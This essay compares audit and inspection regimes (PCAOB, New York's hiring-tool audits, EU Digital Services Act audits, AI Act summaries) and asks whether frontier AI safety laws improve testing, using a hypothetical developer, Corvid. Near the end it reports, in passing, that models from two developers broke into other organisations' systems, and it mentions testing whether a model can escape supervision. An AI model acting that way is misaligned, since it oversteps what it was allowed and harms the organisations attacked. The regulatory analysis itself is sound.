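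These rates don't show whether inspection improves audits. The Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 while inspections continued, so inspection alone doesn't keep quality high. The rates can also change because inspectors choose a different mix of risky audits from year to year. The PCAOB's staff linked the improvement in 2024 to more work in person, better training and closer supervision, changes that firms partly adopted while discussing their faults with inspectors. This explanation is plausible, but the PCAOB is describing the success of its own programme. Showing convincingly that inspection improves audits would require comparing inspected auditors with similar ones who didn't face inspection.

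The fall to 8 percent in 2025 is even harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains it. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms see a draft of each report and can ask the board to change it, and the law keeps those exchanges secret. The article therefore suggests that the inspectors, or the people above them, became more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

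Other results from the same year show that the inspectors could still find faults. They reported serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at each of the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they inspected. They could still have been lenient towards the largest firms in particular. The public can't tell better auditing from weaker inspection, even though the PCAOB publishes far more about its findings than any AI regulator does.

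A deficient audit also doesn't mean that a company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. This is reassuring for investors but doesn't excuse the auditors. If Corvid's auditor approved the virology test without opening the logs, the approval would be no evidence of the test's quality, even if the test later turned out to be excellent.

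### Shared remedies, and where AI differs

Routine checks did not expose the problem in any of the three scandals. University researchers raised the alarm about Volkswagen, the French authorities caught PIP, and a fatal fire discredited the Nimrod's safety case. These cases are famous because the checks failed, so they can't show how often such checks fail. They are more useful for comparing the remedies that followed.

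In several of the remedies, inspectors check something the company did not prepare for them, such as a vehicle's exhaust on an open road, an implant taken from the production line or purchases of raw material. The equivalents for AI are customers' use of the model, complete test transcripts and computing bills.

Another common remedy is to inspect the inspectors. The PCAOB reviews auditors' files, Gujarat sent second teams to recheck the chimneys, and the EU's 2013 recommendation asks governments to supervise how notified bodies conduct their visits. The Illinois law doesn't provide for anyone to review the files of auditors of AI developers.

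The strongest case for surprise concerns what the auditor will examine. The PCAOB doesn't need to hide its inspection dates, because firms don't know which audits it will choose. An AI auditor could likewise announce a visit to Corvid for 10 January and wait until that morning to name the 50 test runs it wants to see. This would keep some of the trust that Hugill and colleagues value without giving Corvid time to tidy those runs.

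But AI models change much faster than most of these products. A developer that released a model every two months would release 18 between surprise visits three years apart. Financial inspections are slow too. The PCAOB's 2024 inspections mostly covered companies' accounts for 2023, and it published the results for the largest firms in March 2025, which was unusually early for the PCAOB. An accountant's faulty method may still be in use after 15 months, but a finding about Corvid 4 would be useful by then only if Corvid had tested later models the same way.

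Regulators will also have very few AI audits to learn from. If Illinois has six large developers, it will receive six audits a year. If each audit has a 20 percent chance of lacking enough evidence, inspectors who reopened all six would find nothing wrong about one year in four (0.8⁶ = 0.26). They couldn't use a yearly rate to tell whether auditors were improving, so they would have to study each audit closely instead.

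The shortage of *accepted test standards* may be a greater obstacle. The EPA had a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides, the French authorities knew which silicone was allowed, and the PCAOB's inspectors compare an auditor's work with detailed written standards. An inspector of AI audits would have no such standard for deciding whether an auditor was right to accept a virology test that gave the model one attempt per question.

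## Have AI mandates improved testing and documentation so far?

A law has improved safety testing if it has led developers to run tests that are more likely to catch a dangerous model. Nobody can observe what developers would have done without the law, so researchers need to compare the same developers before and after it, or compare developers it covers with those it doesn't.

Suppose researchers score the elicitation in safety reports from 0 to 10. In a new law's first year, the average score rises from 4 to 7 among the developers it covers and from 4 to 6 among developers too small for it to cover. The covered developers would probably have improved by about 2 points without the law, so the best estimate of its effect is 1 point. That estimate could be too low if the smaller developers copied the larger ones, or too high if the smaller developers improved less only because they had less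 money.

Researchers also have to measure quality separately from quantity, because Corvid's reports could double in length while its virology test still ran without a search tool.

So far, researchers have studied AI mandates mostly by counting documents and reading them closely. The longest record comes from New York City, whose law covers much simpler systems than frontier models.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

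Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly independent bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The audits compare how often a tool favours people of each sex and race. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, but American regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination.

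For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audit reports and notices to applicants in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice.

The 95 percent of employers with no visible posting didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no visible posting might use no such tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might have put the page where nobody could find it. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count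 the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

These figures measure only publication. The survey found one change in conduct. A company that used automated tools elsewhere had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This may have spared some applicants a biased tool, but it didn't improve testing.

The frontier laws are clearer about whom they cover, because computing power and revenue are easier to establish than how much weight a manager gives a score. But developers have similar discretion over what their frameworks promise. If Corvid's safety report contains no test of whether the model can escape supervision, a reader may be unable to tell whether the omission breaks a promise in Corvid's framework.

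The audits that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below four-fifths. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. A single year-long violation could cost at most $547,500 in fines, while a published audit showing bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

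### What the audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the quality of 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. Finding them took hundreds of hours. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, while 16 percent used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In some audits that used test data, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so those audits reveal nothing about how the tool treats real people.

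Missing information was a much more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is four-fifths (0.8) of the men's. Now suppose another 25 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 25 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40/125, which is 0.64 of the men's rate. If all 25 were women and all advanced, it would be 65/125, which is 1.04 of the men's rate. The published figure of 0.8 is therefore compatible with anything from serious bias against women to a slight advantage for them.

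Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. The true ratio could have been below four-fifths in 70 percent of cases if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The share fell to 28 percent under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the rest.

Audits showed little sign of getting better with practice. The researchers found follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Almost all used the same auditor and the same type of data as before, and some seemed to cover the same period as the previous year's report. Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating a market for auditors and making more information public about some tools. But neither study could measure whether hiring became fairer, which was the purpose of the law.

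### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement system ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

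Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Because these are only potential violations, and some employers may account for more than one, the figures don't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the city's reviewers checked little more than whether an audit existed. They hadn't used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

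Even a perfect review of those 32 companies would have missed the most obvious violations, those by employers that ignored the law entirely. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, made by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department received very few complaints and hadn't checked whether the hotline was passing them on. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

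The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The department has since become more ambitious under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department's biggest settlement so far concerns delivery workers' pay, not hiring tools. The first two years of Local Law 144 are therefore good evidence of what a weakly enforced mandate achieves, but we can infer little from them about what a capable regulator could do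 with the same law.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The annual audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer parallel to the Illinois audit. Very large online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The first 19 companies published their audit reports in late 2024.

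Gjorgjiev (2026) notes that every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied what the auditors of all 19 platforms found about transparency duties, such as publishing reports on content moderation. The audits revealed significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out these duties. Zornetta concludes that mandatory disclosure doesn't solve the problem of unreliable reports unless somebody can verify them.

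Auditors criticized the risk assessments, the DSA's closest equivalent to a frontier developer's safety testing, much less. X was the only platform to receive any negative opinion on them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk it identified with a countermeasure. They rarely asked whether the platform had missed a risk. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

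EY's audit of Facebook shows that an audit can look thorough while avoiding the hard question. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY had copied the text of the law as its audit criteria, sometimes adding Facebook's own definition of a term. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Campaigners had complained that the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram didn't stay switched on, but EY didn't raise the issue. EY also gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports.

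An Illinois auditor could likewise let Corvid decide what its framework means by "suitable benchmarks".

The audits did have the useful side effect of making some of the platforms' internal definitions public. Holznagel learned from them that Facebook defines "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours, and that it suspends users who frequently post illegal content only after seven infringements in a year, and then for 24 hours. Critics can now argue that these limits are too lax. It would be similarly useful to learn what score Corvid considers "expert level".

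*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on duties that concern algorithms, such as the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques include inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure. These techniques suit financial controls that work much the same way from day to day, but are less suitable for an algorithm that responds differently to each user. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them.

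Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, similarly argues that without clear standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines key terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* also criticises the first risk assessments and audits for lacking detail about data, metrics and methods. KPMG (2025), itself one of the auditors, found that the reports were generally consistent in structure, but reports with the same headings can rest on very different tests.

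### The auditor that X replaced

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, was the exception. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and advertising affected the risks on its platform. It reached this conclusion even though the European Commission was already investigating X over the same duties.

Other auditors withheld their opinions in that situation. An industry group that includes the large accounting firms had advised them to, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of the provisions that applied to Facebook. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA and points out that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

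X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO, which belongs to the industry group, gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 companies, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

The episode doesn't prove that X changed auditors to avoid criticism. Companies may change auditors freely, and some EU rules in other fields require them to. FTI's report may also have been harsher partly because X complied less well than other platforms. But the second audit covered less of X's most disputed conduct than the first, and nothing in the system prevented that. If auditors in Illinois adopt the accounting firms' practice, an investigation by the state's attorney general could lead them to leave the most important questions about a developer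 out of its yearly audit.

In the second round, in 2025, Gjorgjiev counts negative opinions for 19 of 23 platforms (83 percent), compared with 18 of 19 (95 percent) the year before. The drop might reflect better compliance, but four of the platforms were new, and cases where the auditor withheld an opinion don't count as negative.

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compares platforms' own first and second reports on risks to public debate and elections. It found no substantive progress in how platforms understood or dealt with those risks. Platforms produced both sets of reports under the DSA, so the comparison can't show whether the law made them take these risks more seriously.

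### Summaries of training data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Mondaq reports that a year later, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the office about compliance.

This count also covers only publication, and it shares some problems with the New York count. Older models have until August 2027, so a missing summary isn't always a breach. We also need to know how many companies owed a summary. Thirty companies without one would be a very poor result if 40 owed one, but a fairly good result if 300 did.

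A published summary does not have to be informative, either. A good summary could, for example, help outsiders judge whether a model had been trained on the questions in a public safety benchmark. If Corvid wrote only that it had trained on "publicly available web data", nobody could use its summary for that purpose.

The requests could provide better evidence about enforcement. Researchers could record what share of the 30 companies publish a summary in the following months, and compare it with the share among similar companies that received no request. They could then grade the new summaries against those that other companies published unprompted. If the new summaries were much less detailed, that would suggest the requests had produced documents but not much disclosure.

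### Frontier developers before and after the laws

Stelling and colleagues published SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, so the grades provide a baseline. The grades varied by subject, both for the median company and for a hypothetical one that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Best practice among peers | Median company |
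|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 39% | 17% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and more than half scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. If the new laws improve frameworks, governance may change first, since appointing a risk officer takes less research than inventing a better test. The overall score could therefore rise without any improvement in testing.

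Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Readers couldn't easily tell whether a company had learned something or was backing away from a promise. SB 53 should help, because it requires large developers to justify material changes publicly. Corvid could still drop its promise of two outside laboratories, but the change would be harder to hide.

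METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an idea of what the laws add to developers' written frameworks. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and marked which passages came from the EU's Code of Practice, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November, METR revised it to take account of SB 53 and added sections on reporting the risks of internal use and on keeping a log of changes.

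Parts of METR's example are much more specific than "suitable benchmarks". It sets a danger level for hacking, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. It also has the developer repeat the full risk assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. But METR leaves blanks for developers to fill in, and warns of the example, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". The example shows what a developer could write under the two sets of rules, but it doesn't show what any developer has done because of them.

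For safety reports, the STREAM researchers could apply their criteria to reports from 2026 and see whether developers describe their biological tests more fully than in spring 2025. An improvement after a law takes effect would not by itself show that the law caused it, because the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, before the EU's duties applied.

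The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex came about a month after SB 53 took effect. The law let a watchdog call it illegal for a company to break its own promise. That is a real change, even though the complaint established neither a violation nor any improvement in OpenAI's testing. How OpenAI resolves the wording it conceded was "ambiguous" will be more telling. It could make the framework more useful by stating more precisely when the safeguards apply, or it could end the dispute without that benefit by narrowing the promise so that the same release would clearly be allowed.

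### Law, competition and the incidents of 2026

The clearest change in frontier testing since 2025 has been in outside evaluators' access to models. Some who once had only days with a model now have placements inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

SB 53 is unlikely to have caused this change, because it doesn't require outside evaluation. The EU's Code is a more plausible cause, since it usually requires it. The AI Office could enforce the Code's rules only from August 2026, a year after they took effect. Later that month, the office asked developers how much access they gave evaluators, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic promised longer placements.

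The promises also came soon after both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. After such a disclosure, a company may want to invite outsiders in regardless of the law, to reassure customers, discourage lawmakers from imposing stricter rules, or find out what else it has missed. Competition could have played a part too, because once one leading developer offers deep access, a rival that doesn't looks secretive.

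Comparing the other large developers could help separate these causes, because the same laws cover them but not all of them have had such an incident. If they give evaluators similar access over the next year, legal pressure or competition becomes a more likely explanation. If only the companies whose models broke out give that access, the incidents were probably decisive.

There are too few developers for much confidence that a mandate caused any improvement. If a law covered six large developers, and each had an even chance of improving its tests the following year without the law, five or more would improve about 11 percent of the time. Because developers watch and copy each other, their decisions aren't independent, which makes such a coincidence more likely.

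The later start dates in New York and Illinois don't provide a comparison group either, because those laws apply to largely the same companies that California already covers. Developers with powerful models but too little revenue for the main duties to apply could serve as one, but few companies of that size can afford to train such a model.

Researchers who want to know whether the Illinois audits work will therefore depend heavily on records from before 2028. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers in New York often replaced old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers had to save permanent copies themselves, and they dropped one report from their study because it disappeared before they had properly preserved it. Someone will need to save developers' frameworks and safety reports from 2026 and 2027 in the same way, and grade the tests in them before the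 first audits begin.
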